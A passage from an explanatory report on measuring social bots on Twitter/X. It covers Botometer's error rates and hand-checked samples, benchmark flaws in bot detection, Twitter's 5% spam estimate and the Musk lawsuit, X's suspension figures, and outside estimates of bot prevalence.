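| Score 0.76 | All | 59% | 20% | about 2% |
| Score 0.76 | German politicians and 928 bots | 24% | 10% | about 6% |
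| CAP 0.25 | All | 55% | 29% | about 4% |
| CAP 0.25 | German politicians and 928 bots | 30% | 18% | about 7% |

If 15% of accounts were bots, a researcher using the stricter-looking threshold of 0.76 would miss four bots in five and report a share of about 5%. Of the accounts the researcher called bots, 41% would be human, so a count can be too low even when it includes many humans. If the true share were 5%, only about 30% of the accounts called bots would be bots, down from 59%. In the German test, that figure would drop from 24% to about 9%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that these figures are illustrations, because politicians and hobbyists' bots represent Twitter as a whole poorly.

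The scores also drifted. Over the three months, 27.2% of the 928 bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once, as did 13.9% of the bots in Botometer's own labelled set. Among humans, 7.4% of German politicians and 0.6% of US politicians crossed it. Some movement is natural because Botometer looks at an account's latest tweets. But a hobbyist's bot is still a bot when its tweets change, so a crossing usually means that Botometer misclassified the account on one side of the threshold. An account needed only one crossing in three months to be counted, though, and crossings in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total. Drift is therefore a bigger problem for studies that name particular accounts as bots than for those that report a percentage.

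### Flagged accounts checked by hand

Politicians are easy to verify but unlike most users. Gallwitz and Kreil instead checked accounts of the kind that published studies had counted as bots. They began with Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger's study of Germany's 2017 election, which reported that the share of social bots among the followers of seven parties rose during the campaign from 7.1% to 9.9%, which would be about 83,000 bots. Using the same threshold of 0.76, Gallwitz and Kreil got their 51.8% in May 2019, or 270,572 supposed bots.

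Gallwitz and Kreil saw no evidence that the followers had changed much, so the tool is the more likely cause, but exactly what happened is unclear. Botometer's 2018 update doesn't obviously explain the rise, because the update seems to have lowered scores.

They sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, 109 in all. They checked when each account had posted, which apps it had used, what it had written and whom it had talked to. They found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, including a woman whose one tweet, in 2017, asked Microsoft for help. Six people had shared at least one tweet through a phone game, and a local party branch often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram.

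Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero, but a sample of 109 can't show that there were none. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts (about 7,300) had been bots, there would still have been a 5% chance of picking 109 humans. It is also hard to tell from a single tweet whether a person or a program wrote it, so the "human" label is uncertain for the accounts that had posted only once. Even if all of those were bots, most of the flagged accounts would still be human.

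Many of these errors involved dormant accounts, so a study of active ones is a fairer test. Adam Dunn and colleagues had scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and, using a threshold of 0.5, counted 197,971 as bots, just under 4%. They gave the list to Gallwitz and Kreil, who sampled 132 accounts from it. Eleven no longer existed, and 116 of the other 121 showed no sign of automation. Their owners included a paediatric nurse practitioner, a former director at the World Health Organization and people who had retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor. The five automated accounts were harmless and included a feed of Dutch research jobs and a program that retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots that Twitter had removed, 88% of the sample would still be human.

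Botometer's false positive rate in the vaccine study was low. If 116 in every 121 flagged accounts were human, it mislabelled about 190,000 people, or 3.7% of all the accounts it scored. But those people outnumbered the real bots on the list by more than 20 to one, so the count was nearly useless. Among the party followers, the same threshold of 0.5 flagged 67% of accounts, and the hand checks suggest that nearly all of those accounts were human. The false positive rate for people tweeting about vaccines would therefore have been far too low to correct the count of party followers.

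Gallwitz and Kreil report that two other teams checked Botometer's results by hand and found much the same. One looked at 500 users from the debate over masks and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other looked at 68 flagged accounts in a study of opinions about vaccines and found one that was automated, which shared articles from a personal blog. Together, the four checks found six automated accounts among the 327 that Botometer had flagged. People can fail to spot a well-disguised bot, so the true number may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for the original counts to be right.

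### Members of Congress and declared bots

In April 2018 Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on the members of the US Congress who used Twitter. With a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 47% of them as bots. When they repeated the test in May 2019, it labelled 0.4%. They suspect that Botometer's makers had added the members to the training data as examples of humans.

A general improvement in Botometer could also have lowered the figure, but that May it still labelled 12% of Nobel laureates as bots, along with 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. That makes special training on Congress the more plausible explanation. If it is right, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's good result for US politicians, from the same spring, is also misleading, because Botometer had already been trained on the correct labels for those accounts.

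Botometer also missed bots that made no attempt to hide. In May 2019 it labelled as human 36% of the bots on a *New Scientist* list and 60.7% of those that Gallwitz and Kreil took from Botwiki. These misses show that its true positive rate depends heavily on the kind of bot, which makes it hard to correct a bot count without knowing which kinds are present. Botometer may have missed spam bots at a different rate, because a bot that posts computer-generated art has little in common with one that advertises a fraud.

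### Why detectors do so well on benchmarks

Papers that introduce new detectors often report near-perfect accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with these results. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) looked for the explanation in the benchmarks, the public collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and compare detectors. For each benchmark, they trained a small decision tree, which classifies an account using at most four yes-or-no questions, and compared its accuracy with the best published result.

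They also trained a random forest on all the benchmarks except one and tested it on the one left out. The last column below gives its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Questions asked | Small tree | Best detector | Forest trained on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
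| midterm-2018 | 1 | 97% | 98% | 77% |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| caverlee-2011 | up to 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| gilani-2017 | up to 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | up to 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

A classifier can tell humans from bots in cresci-2017 by checking whether an account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake". Accounts that have are human, because of how the humans were collected rather than how people and bots behave. They came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program looked for people who mentioned an earthquake and asked them about it. The researchers treated those who replied as confirmed humans.

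Other benchmarks also contain simple clues to which accounts are bots. For twibot-2020, the small tree checks only whether the account is verified. The researchers who built that benchmark started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. For caverlee-2011, the date when the account opened is an important clue. Its bots are the honeypot followers, collected over about eight months from December 2009, and spam accounts rarely lasted long enough to be much older than the project. The tree did worst on rtbust-2019. This fits the pattern, because the researchers had picked out those bots by the timing of their retweets, and the tree had no timing data.

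Simple questions work well within a benchmark, but a rule learned from one benchmark usually doesn't work on the others, which suggests that bots in general are not easy to recognise. Hays and colleagues left out each of ten benchmarks in turn and tested on it detectors trained on the others. For seven of the ten, balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62%. The three exceptions share accounts with other benchmarks or used similar collection methods. A detector can therefore score highly on a benchmark by learning how its builders found the accounts, which doesn't help it classify accounts found in another way.

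The forest used only four numbers per account (followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists that included the account), so a detector with Botometer's thousand features might transfer better, although Hays and colleagues doubt it. The poor transfer might also arise because each benchmark contains a different type of bot, since a detector trained on fake followers shouldn't be expected to find spam. To test this, Hays and colleagues took spam bots from seven collections and trained a small decision tree to predict which collection each came from. It was right 97% of the time. Differences between types of bot also can't explain why a tree could partly tell apart human accounts from six collections, with a balanced accuracy of 43% where guessing would give 17%.

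### How Botometer's makers and their allies reply

*Botometer 101* (2022), a practical guide from the Botometer team, reports a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for version 4. The figure comes from cross-validation, which divides the training accounts into parts, trains the classifier on all but one and tests it on the part left out. The test accounts therefore come from the same collections as the training accounts, and Hays and colleagues would expect a detector to score well under those conditions. Giroux and colleagues report that version 4 got an F1 score of 0.77 on a mixed collection. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and it would be 0.77 if both were 77%.

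*Botometer 101* lists Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test accounts among the training data for version 4. Training on these accounts is a reasonable way to improve the tool, but nobody can then use them to test whether the new version has fixed the faults found with them. The guide also advises researchers to choose thresholds carefully and check results by hand. In its own case study, the result changes when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

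Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) reply to the critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Their group includes members of the Botometer team and builders of several benchmarks that Hays and colleagues examined. They concede that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and say that specialists had warned about its limits for years. That is true, and Hays and colleagues cite some of the warnings, but other researchers still published unchecked counts.

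Their best point is that the critics claim too much. Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing one tool, and Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts. Neither tested methods that look for groups of accounts acting alike, which have led to real discoveries. Cresci and colleagues describe cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified, or independently removed ones that matched researchers' findings. This is good evidence that researchers can find bots, but much weaker evidence that they can count them, because they can find thousands of real bots without knowing how many they missed.

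Cresci and colleagues also object to the definition of a bot in Gallwitz and Kreil's hand checks. Botometer's makers count partly automated accounts as bots, so an evaluator who labels them human understates the tool's accuracy. The objection is fair, but even if the six people who shared tweets through games and the party branch that cross-posted all count as bots, precision among the party followers would be only 7 out of 109, or about 6%. Cresci and colleagues' stronger objection is that Gallwitz and Kreil published no labelling rules and applied their criteria inconsistently. Several independent labellers using written rules would have been more convincing. However, Gallwitz and Kreil did publish the accounts they checked, so readers can check the labels themselves.

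Critics also object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by public figures, whose accounts are often run by media teams. This is a good reason not to generalise from Congress or the president's account, but it doesn't apply to the party followers or the people who tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled those groups from accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots.

Cresci and colleagues argue that Hays and colleagues unfairly compare a general detector with a tiny decision tree fitted to one benchmark. But Hays and colleagues say that their trees would make poor detectors. They used the trees to find out what the benchmarks measure, and a tree can show this when it succeeds by checking for the word "earthquake".

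One operator often creates and runs a whole network of bots, so its accounts resemble one another and differ from those in other networks. Cresci and colleagues reply that the oddities in the benchmarks therefore reflect the bots themselves more than careless collection. This may well explain why a decision tree can tell one group of spam bots from another, but not why the humans in one benchmark had all tweeted about earthquakes. Cresci and colleagues add that nobody could build a fully representative collection, because that would take a random sample of all bots, including those nobody has found. If so, this strengthens the critics' practical conclusion that a detector's error rates on known bots can't be assumed to hold for unknown ones.

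The two sides mostly agree on what a careful researcher should do. Yang and colleagues say the best solution for accounts unlike Botometer's training data is to label a batch of bots and humans from the population under study and train a new classifier on them. Where that isn't feasible, they recommend an existing tool such as Botometer. Cresci and colleagues advise checking some results by hand, even with an established detector, and trying several thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser go further, saying a study that reports the number of bots in a population should, if possible, check every account it flags, or a random sample if there are too many.

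They also warn against comparing the spread of scores in different groups, a popular way to avoid thresholds. In their data, the scores of German politicians, US politicians and other humans had visibly different spreads, though none of them were bots. A higher average score in one group may therefore only mean that its people use Twitter differently.

### Accounts that language models write

The tests of Botometer above all predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Cresci and colleagues say that AI-powered bots evade current detection models, but the papers they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024. More recent work has often examined whether language models make good detectors instead.

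*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (Veit and Lones, 2025) compared two kinds of model on samples from TwiBot-22, a benchmark of a million Twitter users. One kind, which includes BERT and RoBERTa, turns text into numbers for a classifier, as BotPercent's text models do. After training, these models were right about 76% to 77% of the time when given only profile information. The other kind generates text, like the models behind chatbots. Without training them for the task, Veit and Lones gave three small models of this kind a description of each account and asked whether it was a bot. They were right 30% to 57% of the time. Mistral, the least accurate, gave no answer for 45% of the accounts.

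Adding each user's three latest tweets lowered the accuracy of the chatbot-style models by between 4 and 16 percentage points and left the trained models about the same or slightly worse. A better prompt with four labelled examples raised the accuracy of a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, from 55.8% to 65.5%. All the chatbot-style models were small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware, so current models that are much stronger might do better.

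This experiment doesn't measure how well detectors find accounts that use language models to write their posts. TwiBot-22 came out before ChatGPT, so most of its bots probably used templates or copied text. Its labels also come partly from older classifiers, so 77% accuracy means agreement with labels that may be wrong. The experiment does suggest that a few tweets gave little evidence of whether an account was a bot, even when bots wrote more crudely than they can now. Detectors that depend on wording have probably lost the most accuracy since then. Posting times and connections between accounts can still reveal a bot, unless its operator disguises those too.

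A proper test would need accounts known to post a language model's text, and humans active at the same time and on the same topics. Finding the bots without biasing the test is difficult. The fox8 botnet was discovered because some of its accounts posted ChatGPT's stock refusals by mistake, so a detector trained on it may learn to recognise careless operators. The humans should include people who use a chatbot to polish their posts, because a detector could mistake them for bots. X's restrictions on data make both groups harder to collect than they were when researchers built the older benchmarks.

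Until someone measures the new error rates, even comparisons over time can mislead. Take the invented classifier from the earlier examples, which catches 80% of bots and mislabels 10% of humans. If 5% of accounts are bots, it labels 13.5% of accounts as bots. Now suppose bots double to 10% of accounts, but language models make them so much harder to detect that the classifier catches only 40%. It would label 13% of accounts as bots, and a researcher would conclude that the number of bots had fallen slightly.

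## The company's own counts and removals

Twitter's staff could estimate how much spam was on the platform by drawing a random sample of users and checking private account records, without needing a public classifier. From its 2013 share offering until Elon Musk bought it in 2022, the company estimated that under 5% of its users were false or spam accounts. Since then X has mostly publicised how many accounts it suspends, which is a poor guide to how many bots remain.

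### What the 5% figure covered

In 2013 the figure referred to monthly active users, of whom Twitter had about 215 million, according to Business Insider's *Twitter Admits 5% Of Its 'Users' Are Fake*. By 2022 it referred to monetizable daily active users (mDAU). An account counts on any day it uses Twitter while logged in through twitter.com, an app that can show advertisements, or a paid Twitter product, even if it posts nothing. This definition excludes dormant accounts and should also exclude bots that only post through the API, since they never open a page or app that could show an advertisement.

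In its annual report for 2021, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) in the fourth quarter. Average mDAU was then 217 million, which implies fewer than about 10.9 million such accounts on an average day. In a court filing against Musk, Twitter (2022) stressed that the estimate covered only mDAU, not all accounts on the platform.

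In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) said it counted an account as "false or spam" if the account broke one or more of its rules on spam and platform manipulation. The category is therefore not the same as bots. It would exclude a weather bot that follows the rules but include a person who pastes the same advertisement into hundreds of replies.

Twitter's 2014 filings also said that up to 8.5% of monthly active users, about 23 million accounts, used third-party apps that may have contacted its servers automatically, with no sign that the user had done anything. People sometimes quote this higher figure as the company's real bot count, but it included ordinary people whose phone apps fetched new tweets in the background when they weren't looking at Twitter. It also missed any spam bot that a script ran through Twitter's own website.

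### How reviewers judged accounts

Each day Twitter drew 100 accounts at random from mDAU, which gave it about 9,000 a quarter. Several trained reviewers examined each account independently. They could see its public posts and profile, as well as private data such as its contact information and how and when it had registered. They might find, for example, that an account that seemed to belong to someone who reads but never posts had the same contact details as hundreds of others. Twitter drew the sample after its automated systems had removed spam accounts, typically more than a million a day, so the estimate measured only the spam accounts they missed.

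The precision of a random sample depends on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population, so the sample's small share of daily users, which Musk's side ridiculed as less than 0.00005%, doesn't make it imprecise. Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) puts the margin of error for 9,000 accounts at 1 percentage point, which is the margin for a share near 50%. For a share near 5%, the margin is about half a point either way, so chance couldn't have made a true share of 10% look like 5%.

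Reviewers' errors could have made Twitter's estimate too low. If they recognised only half of the spam accounts and never mislabelled a genuine one, a true share of 8% would have come out as 4%. Having several reviewers per account catches careless mistakes, but it doesn't help much with an account convincing enough to fool all of them. Twitter published no error rate for its reviewers, and it warned in its annual report that the true number could be higher than its estimate. Twitter also had an incentive not to look too closely for spam accounts. Musk's side alleged that executives' bonuses had depended partly on mDAU since 2021. Twitter dismissed this as irrelevant without addressing the details.

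Nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise. That would have required a list of the accounts in mDAU, about 70% of which did nothing publicly visible, as well as the private data and the reviewers' detailed instructions. With no outside check, another error in mDAU went unnoticed for three years, until Twitter's own data scientists discovered it. When Twitter introduced a way to link accounts and switch between them in March 2019, it began counting every linked account as active whenever the main one was. The error changed mDAU by less than 1% in the quarters Twitter could recalculate.

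### The dispute over Musk's purchase

Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion and announced in July that he was ending the deal. Twitter sued to make him complete it, and he countersued, claiming among other things that the company had misled investors about spam.

Musk's experts took accounts from the Firehose, the stream of all public tweets and likes, for the first week of July 2022. They scored these "visible accounts" with Botometer and reported that 33% were false or spam. Visible accounts made up about 30% of monetizable daily active users (mDAU). Musk's side argued that even if none of the other 70% were false or spam, such accounts would still make up about 10% of mDAU (33% × 30%). They called this a conservative minimum, at least twice what Twitter had disclosed.

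The calculation assumes that Botometer was right and that the visible accounts all belonged to mDAU. Twitter replied that the Firehose included many accounts outside mDAU. Bots that post through the API are one example, and a bot detector should flag them. Twitter also pointed out that Botometer doesn't apply Twitter's definition of spam, so a harmless earthquake bot would add to the count. According to Twitter, Botometer had rated Musk's own account 4 out of 5 that spring, a score that indicates a probable bot.

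Musk's side never said what threshold it had used, although a Botometer count depends heavily on that choice. Kaicheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, said the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything", according to the BBC's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk's Twitter bot claims*.

The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose exactly 5% of mDAU were spam and all the spam accounts were visible. Spam accounts would then be 5 out of every 30 visible accounts, or 17%. Suppose also that Botometer had the error rates its makers published in 2017, catching 89% of bots and mislabelling 15% of humans, and that the Firehose also contained three bots from outside mDAU for every 100 accounts in mDAU.

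| Step | Share that are false, spam or bots |
|---|---|
| All mDAU | 5% |
| Visible mDAU only | 17% |
| Visible mDAU, as Botometer would measure it | 27% |
| The same, with three outside bots per 100 mDAU | 33% |

The change of population accounts for about 12 of the 28 points between 5% and 33%, Botometer's errors for roughly another 10, and the outside bots for the rest. These assumptions are deliberately favourable to Twitter. If Botometer had the same error rates but there were no outside bots, the corrected share of visible accounts would be 24%. That would put the floor at 7% of mDAU, which is below Musk's 10% but still above Twitter's 5% ceiling. If the tool also mislabelled 22% of humans instead of 15%, the floor would drop to 5%. The 33% figure is therefore not enough to establish whether Twitter was right.

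Checking the reviewers' work would have been a better test. Twitter said it had given Musk's side its verdict on every account it sampled over a certain period. Lawler reported in *Judge rejects Elon Musk’s ‘absurdly broad’ data requests* that the judge also ordered Twitter to hand over more data on 9,000 accounts, though she refused a much broader request. Other trained reviewers could have used those records to judge the same accounts again. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so no court ruled on whose figure was more accurate.

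### What X says it has removed

X's suspension figures are hard to compare because its *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* and *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* both leave spam and platform manipulation out of their totals for enforcement actions. Fortune (2024) reported that X suspended 464 million accounts for spam in the first half of 2024 and 5.3 million for all other reasons.

In March 2026 Wifredo Fernández, who handles government affairs for X, told British MPs that X had permanently suspended just over 799 million accounts for spam and platform manipulation in 2024, according to the transcript of the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). One MP pointed out that X had only about 600 million active users, and the committee's chair asked whether X had more inauthentic accounts than authentic ones. Fernández replied that X didn't include the removed accounts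 in its user count and had stopped many of them before they could post. He added that X blocked billions of attempts to create accounts every day.

Six weeks later, Fernández sent MPs figures for different periods. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026) gives 465.9 million suspensions for "Platform Manipulation and Spam" in the year to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" in the following year. The table shows these figures at a common rate, along with the 208 suspensions a minute that X was reportedly making in April 2026.

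| Period | Suspensions | Per minute |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 464 million | about 1,770 |
| All of 2024 | 799 million | about 1,520 |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 465.9 million | about 880 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 282.6 million | about 540 |
| April 2026 | not given | 208 |

These figures can't all measure the same thing, so they aren't good evidence of a steep fall in spam. If X suspended 464 million accounts in the first half of 2024, the letter's total for its first year leaves fewer than 2 million for the other six months of that year. Nearly all of the remaining 335 million suspensions in 2024 would then have to fall between October and December. But those months are in the letter's second year, for which the total is only 282.6 million.

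The change of category probably explains part of this. The letter lists content spam, engagement spam and unauthorised automation separately from "Multiple Accounts and Coordination", so the second figure may leave them out. The first figure may also cover only half a year, since it is so close to the 464 million. Either way, the letter doesn't show that X had fewer bots in 2025 than in 2024.

X has also announced removals of particular kinds of bot. In October 2025 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a purge of 1.7 million accounts that posted spam replies. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, and Bier objected to people using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). These removals are small compared with X's routine suspensions. At 208 suspensions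 a minute, X would remove 42,000 accounts in under three and a half hours, and the 200,000-account farm it announced in August 2026 in about 16 hours.

A chatbot that replies to popular posts may reach far more people than an account that X deletes seconds after sign-up, so removing a small number of these chatbots can matter more to users than removing a large number of brand-new accounts.

### Why removals do not give prevalence

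Removals are a flow, counted over a period, while prevalence depends on how many bots are present at a given time. The two are linked by how long bots last. If the numbers are steady,

bots present = new bots per day × average days before removal.

Two hypothetical platforms each have 100 million genuine accounts. The first gets a million new spam accounts a day and removes each one after a day. The second gets 100,000 a day but takes 100 days to remove each one.

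| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| New spam accounts per day | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Days before removal | 1 | 100 |
| Removals per year | 365 million | 36.5 million |
| Spam accounts present | 1 million | 10 million |
| Spam share of accounts | 1% | 9% |

The first platform removes ten times as many accounts as the second and has a tenth as many spam accounts present. If it blocked spam accounts at sign-up and counted each block as a removal, it would still report 365 million removals a year but have almost no spam accounts. Repeat registrations also inflate the count. A spammer who opens a new account every morning and loses it every night adds 365 removals a year but never has more than one account at a time.

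X suspended 799 million accounts in 2024, or about 2.2 million a day. About 90,000 of them would have been on the site at any time if they lasted an hour on average, and 22 million if they lasted ten days. X hasn't said which figure is closer. These figures exclude bots that X never caught. A rise in removals can mean more spam, better detection or a stricter rule.

In the 2022 court papers, Musk's side found that Twitter had suspended more than 14 million accounts in the first quarter of that year after counting them in mDAU on at least one day. That is 6% of the quarter's average mDAU of 229 million, which is above Twitter's ceiling. Twitter replied that these accounts had added less than 1 million to the average, or under 0.5%. Both figures can be correct, because an account counted on only a few days adds little to a quarterly average. Together they imply that Twitter counted each suspended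 account on fewer than six and a half of the quarter's 90 days on average. Some suspended accounts lasted much longer, since 4.7 million of those suspended in the last quarter of 2021 had also been counted in the quarter before. Twitter added that some of the suspended accounts may have behaved legitimately until someone hacked them or their owners broke a rule.

Large purges can leave the number of active users almost unchanged. Fortune (2018) reported that Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, equal to about a fifth of its monthly active users at the time. Monthly users fell by only about 1 million that quarter, to 335 million, so most of the suspended accounts had probably not been active.

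To estimate how common bots are today, X would have to review a random sample of active accounts, much as Twitter did. European law doesn't require this. The Digital Services Act requires X to report its moderation decisions and its average monthly users in the EU, and lets platforms leave bots out of the user count if they can do so without extra tracking.

At the March hearing, an MP asked Fernández whether all of X's 600 million active users were real, and he said yes. SpaceX, which now owns X, has been more cautious with investors. In the filing for its 2026 share offering, it reported about 550 million monthly active users across X and the chatbot Grok, and 1.3 billion "supported accounts" active over the year to March. According to the filing, as quoted in Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy*, a supported account can be a human or a bot,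 and the total "may include fake, spam or bot accounts if they are active".

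## Outside estimates of the share of bots

Outsiders couldn't repeat Twitter's review of sampled users, so most of them estimated the share of bots from public posts. Their results range from about 7% to 66%. Most of these estimates leave out the many people who read X without posting, and some count posts instead of accounts. Several of the disagreements disappear when the estimates being compared cover the same population, but estimates for similar groups of users can still differ by a factor of two or three.

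### Active English-language accounts

The best-known estimate, from Varol and colleagues, is that 9% to 15% of active accounts are bots. They monitored a stream of about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and selected the English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times in those three months, about 14 million accounts. They scored these with an early version of Botometer, using the threshold that was most accurate on their labelled accounts. Botometer flagged 9% as bots when trained only on data from the honeypot, and up to 15% when trained on accounts that volunteers had labelled.

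The range reflects only the effect of changing the training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. On labelled accounts, the team measured a false positive rate of 15%, which would produce a measured share of 15% even if there were no bots. The rate was probably lower across the 14 million accounts, because the volunteers labelled equal numbers from each tenth of the score range, which made borderline cases unusually common in their sample. After weighting each part of the score range by how many accounts fell in it, the team estimated that the honeypot-trained classifier was 86% accurate. If it flagged 9% of accounts and got 14% wrong, the true share could be as high as 23% (if every error was a missed bot) or as low as 5% (if every flagged account was human and the remaining errors were missed bots).

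Varol and colleagues thought even 15% might be too low, because some bots could have fooled the volunteers. But their count may also include people. One of the three groups of bots they found was accounts that used apps to share news links or activity from YouTube and Instagram. They noted that some of these might belong to people who had stopped using Twitter while their apps kept posting.

USC Viterbi's *Twitter Bot Analysis Receives Wide Media Coverage* (2017), from the engineering school where one of the researchers worked, extended the estimate to a larger population, putting the number of likely bots at up to 48 million monthly users. That is 15% of 320 million, roughly Twitter's total at the time, which included people who rarely tweeted or didn't use English. Researchers behind the estimate were more cautious in Nieman Lab (2022), writing that estimating the percentage of bots had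 become very difficult and that debating its accuracy might miss the point.

### Bots' share of links and posts

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, counted links instead of accounts. According to its *Methodology* (2018), researchers listed the websites people linked to most often and kept 2,315 of them. Between 27 July and 11 September 2017, they collected 1,156,837 tweets linking to those sites, from 140,545 accounts with English as their profile language. Only 636 of the accounts had "bot" or "automat" in their profile descriptions, so Pew used Botometer and treated any account scoring 0.43 or more as a suspected bot. According to Pew's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), a threshold near 0.43 gave the highest accuracy on 206 accounts that a third party had labelled.

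Suspected bots posted 66% of the links in the study, and 89% of the links to sites that collect stories from elsewhere. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active humans. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) quotes several of the study's results, including the 66% figure.

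These figures don't mean that two-thirds of accounts were bots. If bots are a share *p* of accounts and post a share *s* of links, then each bot posts on average

*s*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *s*))

times as many links as each human. If bots were 15% of accounts, they would have to post 11 times as many links each as humans did to reach 66%. If they were 5%, it would be 37 times as many. A program that posts every headline from a news site could easily do that.

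Classification errors could still have inflated the 66%. Botometer tended to mislabel unusually active people as bots, and in a count of links, mislabelling one person who posts 100 links adds as much error as mislabelling 100 people who post one each. Pew Research Center found that leaving out verified accounts made little difference, which suggests that newspapers' own automatic feeds did not post most of the links.

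Similarweb's *Bots Likely Not A Big Part of Twitter’s Audience* (2022) estimated the share of bots by counting humans. Similarweb, a web-analytics company, tracks how a panel of people use websites and apps. From this it estimated that Twitter had 40.3 million monetizable daily active users (mDAU) in the United States in the second quarter of 2022. Twitter had reported 41.5 million. If the first number covers only humans, about 3% of the reported users could be bots. This is only weak support for Twitter's claim of under 5%, because if the true number of humans were 5% lower than estimated, bots would make up about 8%.

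Similarweb also said that bots produced 20.8% to 29.2% of Twitter's American content, a range it calculated without examining any bots. It combined Twitter's ceiling of 5 bots per 100 daily users with its own estimate that 19 in 100 users were humans who posted on a given day. If all 5 bots posted, each as much as one of those humans, they would produce 5 / (5 + 19), or 20.8%, of the content. For the higher figure, Similarweb assumed that each bot produced 1.57 times as much as a human, a ratio from *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), a study of hand-labelled accounts.

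Both figures are therefore based on the assumption that every bot posts every day. If bots were as likely as humans to post nothing, the same calculation would give between 5% and 7%. The calculation also uses 5% as the share of bots, although Twitter said the share was below 5%.

### A survey by Musk's expert witness

Ferrara, one of the researchers behind the 2017 estimate, reviewed earlier research and concluded that 9% to 21% of accounts and 18% to 30% of content were spam. Musk hired him in the summer of 2022 to investigate bots for the court case against Twitter, according to CBS News' *As Twitter's new owner, Musk gets his chance to defeat bots*. Ferrara discloses in the review that he was a trial expert in the case, but he doesn't say for which side, and the acknowledgements list no funder. It is unclear whether Musk's side paid for the review.

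The survey has problems regardless of who paid for it. Of the seven studies it summarises, only the one by Varol and colleagues looked at accounts in general. Five covered elections, a referendum, a political leak or Covid-19, and Pew's looked at links rather than accounts. The survey estimates that about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts are spam, give or take 2 points, but doesn't explain the calculation. The four shares of accounts it reports average about 16%.

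The survey's summary table also wrongly lists 99.4% as the accuracy of a study of the 2018 American midterm elections. In the passage Ferrara quotes from that study, 99.4% is the share of accounts without a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended. That figure does not measure whether Botometer classified the other accounts correctly. The table also treats bots as spam, even though a bot that posts newspaper headlines may not break any rule.

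A 2018 test that Ferrara quotes suggests that outside estimates can be too low as well as too high. An independent team ran Botometer on samples from several known groups of bots. The tool flagged 97% of one set of fake followers but fewer than 3% of the accounts sampled from a network of 500,000 bots. A count based on that version of Botometer would have missed almost the whole network.

### BotPercent on Musk's polls, cryptocurrency and politics

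Tan and colleagues used BotPercent to compare communities instead of estimating a share for all of Twitter. The threshold was in effect 50%.

Tan and colleagues' most publicised finding concerns two polls that Musk posted in late 2022, one on reinstating Donald Trump's account and one on whether Musk should step down as head of Twitter. By their measure, about 8% to 14% of the accounts that liked, retweeted or replied to the polls were bots. Twitter didn't reveal who had voted, so the share of bots among voters may have been different. The researchers say bots could have changed the outcomes, because both results were close.

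Bots could have changed the result of the Trump poll but are unlikely to have changed that of the poll on Musk's job. Trump's reinstatement won 51.8% to 48.2%. If bots cast 14% of the votes, more than 63% of them would have had to vote for reinstatement to change the result. If they cast 8%, about 73% would have had to do so. The poll on Musk's job ended 57.5% to 42.5%. Even if bots cast 14% of the votes and all backed the winning side, that side would still have won 50.6% of the remaining votes.

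In the last week of December 2022, Tan and colleagues also examined replies to 28 celebrities in six fields. Bots made up a much larger share of the accounts replying to cryptocurrency figures than of those replying to people in any other field, and the share was also generally above average in technology. The most partisan news outlets had the highest shares of bots in their replies. Pew studied links rather than replies, and found that suspected bots posted 57% to 66% of links to news sites with politically mixed audiences but only 41% to 44% of links to sites with mostly liberal or conservative ones. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a bot that automatically links to a centrist newspaper's stories is unlikely to be the kind that argues in replies to a partisan one.

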